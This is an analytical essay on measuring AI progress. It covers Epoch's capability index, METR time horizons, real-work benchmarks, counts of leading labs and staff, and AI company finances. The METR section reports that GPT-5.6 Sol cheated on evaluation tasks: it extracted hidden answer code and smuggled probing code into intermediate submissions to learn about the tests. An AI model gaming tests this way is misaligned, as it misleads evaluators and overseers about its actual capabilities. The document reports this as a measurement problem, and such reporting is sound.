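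The revision breaks the series. A week later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 164 in an Epoch analysis that seems to date from before the change. The difference is ten points in under three months, or most of a normal year's progress, but some of it may come from the new method.

Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* describes another, earlier break, when Epoch stopped scoring each configuration of a model separately and began giving each model one value, based on its best result on each benchmark. One value per model is easier to use, but the best of several noisy results is usually a little too high, and models tested in more configurations have more chances of a lucky result.

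### METR's time horizon

METR uses the same S-shaped curve, but it gets the difficulty of each task from people instead of from other models' scores. This gives the scale a unit that anyone can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

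chance of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

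A model with a 50% horizon of two hours averages about 50% success on two-hour tasks, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

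The human times are approximate. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. Leaving out failed attempts biases the times downward, since people who would have needed a very long time may have given up.

### Revisions to the time horizon

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so there were few left that the best models failed. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks and new software for running them. METR also removed some flawed tasks, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but individual values changed a lot.

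On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A penalty that flattens the curve would overstate the horizon of a model that passes most of the tasks, because the curve would fall to 50% at a longer task length. The update log on METR's main page records the correction but not its size.

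| Model | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks | After the March fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 14 h 30 min | about 12 h |

The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, which is less than three months of progress if horizons double every four months. The revision had a larger effect on the growth rate. With the January tasks, the doubling time fell from the original seven months to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those rates imply about 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year, so the choice of starting year changes a forecast far more than the March fix does.

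The values are much less certain for the strongest models. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range equals about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

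The next problem was cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had evaluated using the same standard harness.

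METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as failures must give the lowest result and counting them as successes the highest, while a compromise such as leaving them out gives something in between. The top figure is 24 times the bottom one, which is about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. A few decisions about individual tasks could therefore change the result enormously. METR didn't consider any of the values a reliable measure. A dataset should give the whole range with an explanation, or leave the entry blank.

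The 11.3-hour figure probably underestimates what Sol could do, since it may have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. But the figure is safer for questions about what Sol demonstrably did. METR also warns that the prompts in the test software can affect how often a model cheats.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new time horizon plot includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should reduce the problem at the top of the scale, but they also break the series again. Joining the new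 values to Time Horizon 1.1 would require models that METR has measured with both versions.

The same article says that horizons doubled every four months in the original plot. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to recent estimates. Secondary reports often mix up the versions, so a collector should take horizons only from METR's own data.

### How far to trust one number

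A single number hides differences between abilities. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable led on software engineering alone, with 167 to Astra's 164. Epoch therefore publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A forecaster interested in automated programming should use the software index, although it is based on fewer benchmarks.

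A single scale works even worse for comparing AI with people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on hard science questions. Many models do the opposite, and no single ranking can reproduce both patterns. The analysis instead used four scales, for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests, and predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did.

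The four numbers are harder to estimate, though. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six, so repeated runs of the statistical program produced different sets of four abilities. The runs produced consistent abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The single index is therefore still more practical for measuring the pace of progress among models, while the four-part version better shows where models remain behind people.

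Developers also choose which results to publish, and they can tune their models to well-known tests. In response to concerns about selective reporting, Epoch says that it runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. This should reduce the bias but not remove it. Epoch's answer to tuning is weaker. It concedes that the index can overestimate some models and that developers of downloadable models seem to tune more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind the leading closed models than the index indicates.

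METR avoids selective reporting by running all its tests itself, but it doesn't have the capacity to test every model. As of August 2026, its chart lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says people shouldn't treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. When a frontier model is missing, progress can seem to pause and then jump.

The ECI also has little informative data at the top, though for a different reason than METR. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% would imply an index of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because the curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. Extending the curve to Astra's score of 97.6% gives about 180, far above the 166 that Epoch calculated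 from all its benchmarks. The post warns against taking its exact curves seriously, but their flatness near the top is still a reason not to infer overall capability from one nearly perfect score.

Harder benchmarks solve this only after enough models have been tested on them. Few models have scores on a new benchmark, so its difficulty and slope are uncertain just when forecasters need them to place the newest model. Anthropic's private version of the index is an extreme case. It uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and too few results link these to public benchmarks for its values to be comparable with Epoch's, according to a profile of Epoch AI on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's site.

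Even so, enough noisy values can reveal a large change fairly soon. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a single, sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and it reliably detected the change within two to three months. A gradual acceleration would presumably take longer to detect.

The two scales also provide a rough check on each other. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every 4.3 months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both scales rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

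### Testing models on real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

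Epoch has tested AI models more directly on its own staff's work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave models some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average.

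That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. A chart that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still have the wrong numbers, and correcting it could take an employee as long as starting again. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led the ECI by then, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

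This is good evidence that a high ECI does not mean a model can replace staff, especially since it comes from Epoch, which publishes the index. But Epoch is a single research institute, and a model that fell short there might meet the standard at an employer with more routine work. The result is weaker evidence against using the ECI to rank models, because the two leaders in October's test were also the two highest on the index in September.

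The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its researchers give AI agents real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation, and human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional produced. An agent passes a project only if its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate for Claude Opus 4.8.

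A forecaster who saw only that 15.8% might conclude that AI was barely useful, while one who saw only the ECI might expect it to replace most office workers soon. Tests of real work cost more to run because people have to judge every result, and the standard can drift as the judges change. To limit the drift, a collector could mix some old results from both people and models, unlabelled, into each new round of judging and check whether the judges still give them the same marks.

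## Counting the organisations that build AI

Forecasters want to know how many organisations could build a model like the best ones, because that number affects how hard developers compete and how many parties would have to join an agreement to slow down. Changes in the number also show how fast a capability spreads. Benchmark scores don't measure it, since they only show how good the best models are. For 2025 the count could be 5, 12 or 3,499, depending on the definition.

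### Who is a leading lab?

*AI safety forecasting questions* defines a leading lab as one that, within the last two years, has done a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time of that run. Dozens of questions on the 2023 list depend on this definition, such as whether any leading lab will lack an internal safety team, and whether Israel or India will have a leading lab by 2045. According to a note under one of them, it could be valuable for a group to maintain a list of leading labs over time.

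Such a list can be compiled from compute estimates. The best basis is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the largest developers have since disclosed too little for anyone to apply the rule confidently in 2026. It covers 12 developers, and the largest run is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is two orders of magnitude lower, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so all 12 qualify. Alibaba also qualifies, with a model of 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to at least 13. With a margin of one order of magnitude, only xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta qualify.

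These counts compare every model with the largest run in mid-2025. The 2023 definition is easier to meet because it compares each run with the largest one at the time. Before Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the largest run on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model from 2024 needed only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to be within one order of magnitude.

| Margin | Compared with the largest run in mid-2025 | Compared with the largest run when each model came out |
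|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 5 | at least 12 |
| Two orders of magnitude | at least 13 | at least 15 |

The words "at the time" therefore change the count almost as much as a tenfold change in the margin. The figure of 15 includes DeepSeek and 01.AI, two Chinese developers with smaller models. The figure is probably much too low, because Epoch compiled the list to find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and this version of the rule covers models down to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

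The rule also counts developers that few people would call leading. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a 100-fold gap equals 2.9 years of growth. A lab then keeps its status for another two years, so it can be almost five years behind and still count. The Saudi oil company Aramco and Inflection AI both qualify. Inflection released its last model on the list in March 2024, the month most of its staff left for Microsoft, and would have remained a leading lab until March 2026.

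The choice of margin matters for the many questions about the share of leading labs that follow some safety practice. If the five largest developers all published risk assessments and nobody else did, the share would be 100% with the narrow margin and at most 38% with the wide one. The narrow margin, measured on the date of the count, is better for questions about an agreement among frontier developers, and the wide one for tracking how far the ability to train large models has spread.

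Even the count of five is uncertain. Meta's place depends on Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch listed it at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's largest estimate for a Google model is 5.0 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, though Google's later models, for which Epoch has no estimate, were probably larger. Maintainers of the list should record each training run with its date and uncertainty range, and calculate each lab's status from these records. Users could then apply whichever margin they need, and a borderline developer could be listed as "probably leading" instead of being added or removed with each revision.

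### Other counts

| Count | Recent figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 in mid-2025 | How many have reached a fixed scale |
| Developers within some months of the best score | Depends on the test and the cutoff | How many can match recent capabilities, by any method |
| Newly funded AI companies | 3,499 in 2025 | How many businesses investors back as AI companies |

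A fixed threshold is simple to apply, but it's important to count developers, not models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, so the number of models can rise a lot without any new developer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. At the mid-2025 average of 2.75 models per developer, that would mean 37 to 111 developers. The true number would probably be lower, because companies already above the threshold will keep releasing models.

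In spring 2025 Epoch AI labelled a model in its database "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release, and it later widened the label to the top ten. This series break would raise the count of frontier developers even if nothing else had changed.

To count by capability, a collector takes each developer's best score and finds the date on which any model first reached it. The time since that date is the developer's lag, and the count includes every developer whose lag is within a chosen cutoff. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best model with downloadable weights on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai would therefore be counted under a one-year cutoff but not a six-month one. This count can include developers that need little compute because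 they have efficient methods or learn from other companies' models. It is probably the best of these counts for tracking the spread of a dangerous capability, but it understates how many organisations have the capability, because anyone can run a model with downloadable weights.

The count of newly funded AI companies covers a different population, since most of them presumably build products on somebody else's model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 3,499 for 2025, including 1,953 in the US, 172 in the UK and 161 in China. The Chinese figure probably understates activity, because the data cover private investment and leave out state funds.

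The world total rose 70.8% in a year, which implies 2,049 companies in 2024. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprinted the same figure from the previous edition, so the 2024 total appears unrevised. But part of the rise may come from changes in how companies describe themselves. The data provider, Quid, finds AI companies by searching for keywords in company descriptions and websites, so it may start counting an accounting-software firm as an AI company after the firm adds an assistant and rewrites its home page. The number of generative AI companies grew 45%, from 214 to 311, while the number of other AI companies grew 74%. The opposite pattern would be more likely if new developers of language models and image generators had driven the rise.

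The funding threshold is also ambiguous. Stanford HAI describes the companies as having received over $1.5 million since 2013, while Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) describes them as having received an investment of that size in the given year. A company that raised $1 million in 2024 and another $1 million in 2025 would pass the first test but not the second. Neither source adjusts the threshold for inflation, so it has become easier to pass since 2013.

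### Mergers, joint projects and borrowed models

Google owned both Google Brain and DeepMind for nine years before it merged them into Google DeepMind in 2023. The merger reduced the number of laboratories by one but left the number of companies unchanged. Stanford HAI avoids this discrepancy by classifying DeepMind's research under Google. That is the right choice for questions about agreements, since one parent company could commit both laboratories. Counting laboratories is better for measuring how many independent teams are trying different approaches.

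The merger of xAI with SpaceX in 2026 didn't reduce the number of developers either, because SpaceX is a rocket company and wasn't a rival developer of large models. But Epoch AI now calls the developer SpaceXAI, so a program that counts distinct names would count it twice. The solution is to give each laboratory a permanent identifier and record its name and owner separately, with the dates of any changes.

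A collector has to decide who gets credit for joint projects. Microsoft and Nvidia trained the language model Megatron-Turing NLG 530B together in 2021. Crediting each company with half a model keeps the total number of models correct, but fractions don't work for counting leading labs. Giving both full credit may overstate how many companies could train such a model alone. It helps to record who supplied the computers and who did the research. DataHub's copy of Epoch's database lists a column for the type of organisation that sponsored the compute, but a count of developers would also need the sponsor's name.

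The same database records the base model and the fine-tuning compute in separate columns, which is enough to handle companies that adapt someone else's model. Only the company's own compute should count. For example, a company that uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has contributed about 0.03% of the total. Crediting it with all of the compute would make it look like a leading lab. A company that trains someone else's model for much longer will qualify once its own compute is large enough.

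Epoch AI follows a similar principle in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which doesn't count fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B as separate models. Its *AI Companies Documentation* (2025) distinguishes companies that develop their own models from those, such as Perplexity, that build products on third-party models. But the dataset has no formal criteria for choosing companies, and it started with only seven. Epoch AI says it has not yet covered Alibaba because too little data is available. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, more than any organisation except OpenAI and Google, so the dataset is a poor basis for counting developers.

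### Assigning a developer to a country

Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author belongs to an institution there, so an international project can count for several countries. By this rule, the US had 50 notable models in 2025, China 30, South Korea 5 and the UK 1. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) instead uses the location of the authors' primary organisation, which should reduce double counting but requires someone to decide which organisation is primary.

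The British figure depends heavily on where an institution is considered to be "based". Google had 12 notable models in 2025, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If every model with an author in London counted as British, the UK would surely have more than one. Stanford HAI seems to treat Google's researchers as belonging to an American institution wherever they work.

Either treatment can be right. The American government can pressure the parent company, but British law applies to the London office, and a third country may host the computers. A dataset should record the countries of the laboratory, its owner and its main data centres in separate columns. The list's questions about a first Israeli or Indian leading lab need to specify which of these countries counts, because otherwise a large foreign office could settle the question.

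### Counting the people

Counting staff raises the same problem of deciding where an organisation ends. Epoch distinguishes figures for a whole company, its AI division, a single role and contractors. For Google it uses the AI division, since most of Google's employees do other work. It warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's total, which includes the kind of support staff that the Google figure may omit. Companies also outsource different tasks, so two developers can use the same amount of labour but report different numbers of staff.

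Evidence for staff counts comes mostly from company statements and press reports, and even official documents can be misleading. Epoch lists OpenAI as having 52 staff at the end of 2016 and labels the figure "confident", but it comes from a tax form that gives the number of individuals employed during the calendar year. That number includes anyone who left during the year, so the count at the end of December may have been lower.

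The 2023 list has a stricter test for researchers, counting only people who have co-authored at least one paper while at the organisation. Outsiders can check this, but the count depends on how much the organisation publishes, so a laboratory that becomes more secretive will seem to lose researchers. A single report with more than a thousand authors, such as Google's first paper on Gemini, raises the count because many engineers and managers are then counted as researchers.

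One question on the list is how many people on LinkedIn have "AI" or "machine learning" in their job titles, a count that doesn't depend on publications. The search would miss many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose title is "member of technical staff", and it might include salespeople who add "AI" to their titles when it becomes fashionable. People are also slow to update their profiles, and few people in China use the site. The count is better for tracking the popularity of the label than for comparing laboratories.

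Movement between countries is even harder to measure. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. That means for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the latest year. The report covers this under authors and inventors, so it may detect a move only when someone publishes or files a patent from a new address. If so, many recent movers won't have appeared yet, and later editions may revise the latest drop. Forecasters should wait for the next edition before treating it as a trend.

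Job advertisements can show a shift in hiring before it reaches the staff figures, and Epoch keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. But advertisements reflect whom companies want to hire, and a single one may cover several jobs or a job that the company never fills.

Safety researchers are the hardest group to count. The list includes a question on what fraction of researchers at leading labs will work on safety rather than capabilities, tagged as possibly unresolvable. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably could reasonably belong to either group. Companies also have a reason to define safety broadly when they announce the size of their safety teams.

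Paper authorship is probably biased in the same direction, because a company has less to lose by publishing safety research than by publishing the methods behind its best model. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety. If 80% of the safety researchers publish and 20% of the others do, there will be 80 safety authors and 180 others. Safety researchers will then make up 31% of the laboratory's published authors, although they are only 10% of its researchers.

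Another question on the list suggests a partial remedy: a panel of researchers would read a random sample of papers labelled "alignment" and judge how many are relevant to the risk of AI taking over. A collector could multiply the number of self-described safety researchers by the share of their papers that such a panel judges relevant. This would correct for loose use of the label but not for unpublished work, so the collector would also need each laboratory to report its staff by team, using a definition written by someone outside the laboratory.

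## Investment, spending and revenue

Companies already keep accounts, and they must publish them before selling shares to the public. Anthropic first did so on 26 October 2026, in a registration statement called an S-1. Collectors can use the filing to check several years of leaks and estimates about one of the largest AI developers. It also shows how different the figures that people call "AI funding" can be.

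### Six quantities

All the examples in the table except capital expenditure are about Anthropic. The spending and revenue figures come from its IPO filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and *Anthropic IPO*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) describes the May funding round, and Bogaart and colleagues give the capital expenditure figure.

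| Quantity | Definition | Input or demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | Money that investors pay for new shares in a private company | Input, once the company spends it | $65 billion in May 2026 |
| Valuation | The price of one share times the number of shares | Neither; it reflects what investors expect | $965 billion after that round |
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers | Input, after a delay | $156 billion by large technology firms in the first quarter of 2026 |
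| Compute spending | What a developer pays for computing power over a period | Input, but partly a result of demand | $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Training cost | The cost of the computation in one training run | Input | "Many millions of dollars" |
| Revenue | What a company earns from customers over a period | Demand | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |

Companies can hold investment for a long time before spending it on computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

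A valuation is an even poorer guide to spending. In May, investors bought about 7% of Anthropic, and the price they paid set the value of the other 93%, which nobody bought that month. A higher valuation can also produce a large loss on paper. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was $0.7 billion. An accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of the net loss, mostly because notes that convert into shares had become more valuable.

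AI companies' compute spending covers both research and serving customers. Epoch AI used leaked figures to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Only the research spending is clearly an input to progress, since inference spending grows as customers use the models more.

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, which is a small part of the research budget. Outsiders can estimate that cost by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Rental prices from 2024 would give a different estimate.

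Revenue is good evidence of demand because customers are spending their own money, but it misses people who use AI for free. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

### Where the figures come from

Accounts filed with a regulator are the most reliable source. US rules require an auditor to examine the annual figures, though usually not the quarterly ones. In its filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4,585 million for 2025. A collector still has to record which profit measure a company uses. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules and an operating profit of $2.5 billion by its own adjusted measure.

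Companies such as PitchBook and Quid, the AI Index's provider, sell access to databases of funding rounds compiled from announcements, filings and investors. These databases are good sources for the size and date of a completed round but contain much less about a private company's spending. Before Anthropic's S-1 appeared, PitchBook (2026) still treated it as unknown whether a special class of shares gave the company's founders control.

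Leaked figures vary more in accuracy. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from press reports, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, while the actual filing implies $4.7 billion. The leaked second-quarter projection was $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit, and the filed results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. Leaked costs were less accurate. Epoch estimated Anthropic's total 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, while the accounts imply $12.6 billion, or $11.1 billion without a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The leaked loss excluded depreciation, which probably explains part of the gap.

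A leak can also be accurate but incomplete. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cites billing data showing that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon Web Services in the first nine months of 2025. This figure excludes Anthropic's spending with other suppliers.

Financial estimates based on hardware and rental prices are the least reliable, because errors multiply. If the number of chips is wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the price by a factor of 1.4, the spending estimate can be wrong by a factor of 2.1. But these estimates may be the only option for a company that publishes nothing. Spending can also be estimated from a capacity forecast. OpenAI forecasts that its data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an illustration. Epoch AI's *The finances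 of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so the extra capacity would require somebody to invest about $380 billion.

Epoch AI's database of AI companies, last updated on 23 November 2026, covers revenue, funding, staff and compute spending. It's the best starting point, but a collector should replace its leaked and estimated values when companies publish their accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed any public listing until 2027, so its accounts will take longer to appear.

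### Run rates and booked revenue

A *run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, gives the formula in Anthropic's filing:

run rate = 13 × usage fees from the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Anthropic says its run rate, the revenue it would book in a year at its current pace of sales, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in late May 2026. It booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Because sales were rising, April and May must have brought in less than two-thirds of the second-quarter total. Revenue from January through May was therefore below $12.5 billion, about a quarter of the run rate.

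The figures for 2025 show how to convert one measure into the other. A year's booked revenue is roughly the average run rate during that year. Epoch AI (2025) puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion when the year began. If it then grew by the same percentage every month,

average run rate = (end − start) / ln(end / start) = (9 − 1) / ln(9 / 1) ≈ $3.6 billion

Growth by the same dollar amount each month would give $5 billion. The filed figure, $4.6 billion, lies between the two estimates. Recording the December run rate as 2025 revenue would have given almost twice the true amount.

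The short window also makes run rates noisy, because an extra $100 million in usage fees over 28 days adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July, stood at about $71 billion on 30 September and reached $81 billion a month later. If the July figure is from the end of the month, the run rate grew at a pace of 1.7 times a year in August and September and 4.9 times a year in October. Anthropic warns that holidays can affect usage, so neither rate is safe to forecast from. It also says that nobody outside the company has verified the $81 billion figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

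Companies can also define run rate differently. On 29 September, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion (*Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the higher figure mainly to an attempt to match Anthropic's method. Reuters had also reported the $70 billion figure in September, citing its own source, but that report wasn't independent evidence because OpenAI had given the number to investors.

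The companies differ mainly in how they count sales through cloud providers. Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue, then pays for the computing power and gives the provider a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of such sales and didn't pay for the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, so OpenAI's old rule would have reduced Anthropic's revenue that year from $4.6 billion to about $2.8 billion. Adjusting revenue this way requires adjusting compute spending too.

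Run rates are still useful because they come out sooner than accounts. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate, although its run rate had reached nearly $50 billion by September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinting a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the run rate was still around $50 billion at the end of November. That gives forecasters a sign of stalled growth weeks before the quarter ends. But a question about annual revenue should resolve by booked revenue.

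### Compute spending by the leading developers

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The estimate probably comes from the listing documents rather than from chip counts, since "compute and infrastructure" is also the name of a cost line in Anthropic's accounts.

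The $10 billion figure covers three months and the $433 million figure covers all of 2023, so dividing one by the other, which gives 23, understates the growth. At an annual rate, the recent figure is close to $40 billion, about 92 times the 2023 total. The midpoints of the two periods are about 3.1 years apart, so spending grew by a factor of roughly 4.2 a year, which agrees with Epoch's rounded figure of 4.

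Annualising one quarter also multiplies any short-term spending in it by four. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $5 billion of short-term compute in that quarter. Without it, the annual rate would be about $20 billion and growth since 2023 about 3.4 times a year. Excluding short-term compute therefore changes the estimated growth rate fairly little, but it greatly lowers the estimate of current spending.

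Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025.

Contracts give some evidence about next year's spending. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Some payments run to 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. This is about 1.8 times the third-quarter rate, which suggests that spending will keep growing, though perhaps more slowly. The long-term total is less certain. When it stood at $895.4 billion a week earlier, about $213.8 billion of it was conditional or cancellable, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes another $150–175 billion of possible payments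 that the total excludes.

### Counting the same money twice

Suppose Google invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it on Google's cloud, and Google uses the proceeds to buy servers. Investment, compute spending, cloud revenue and capital expenditure each rise by $10 billion. Adding them gives $40 billion, but Google has bought only $10 billion worth of new servers.

Real deals have a similar structure. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other business partners arranged to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Ehsan points out that it is hard to tell how much of the cloud providers' sales would exist without their own investments. Gains on those investments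 can also make their profits misleading. Amazon's second-quarter profit in 2026 included a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain, mostly because its stake in Anthropic rose in value.

A collector can avoid double counting by counting money at only one point in the chain of payments. Capital expenditure is the right measure of how much hardware the industry is building, and compute spending is the right measure of how much a particular developer uses. The data on investment rounds should include a column that marks investors who are also suppliers, so users can calculate totals that exclude their investments.

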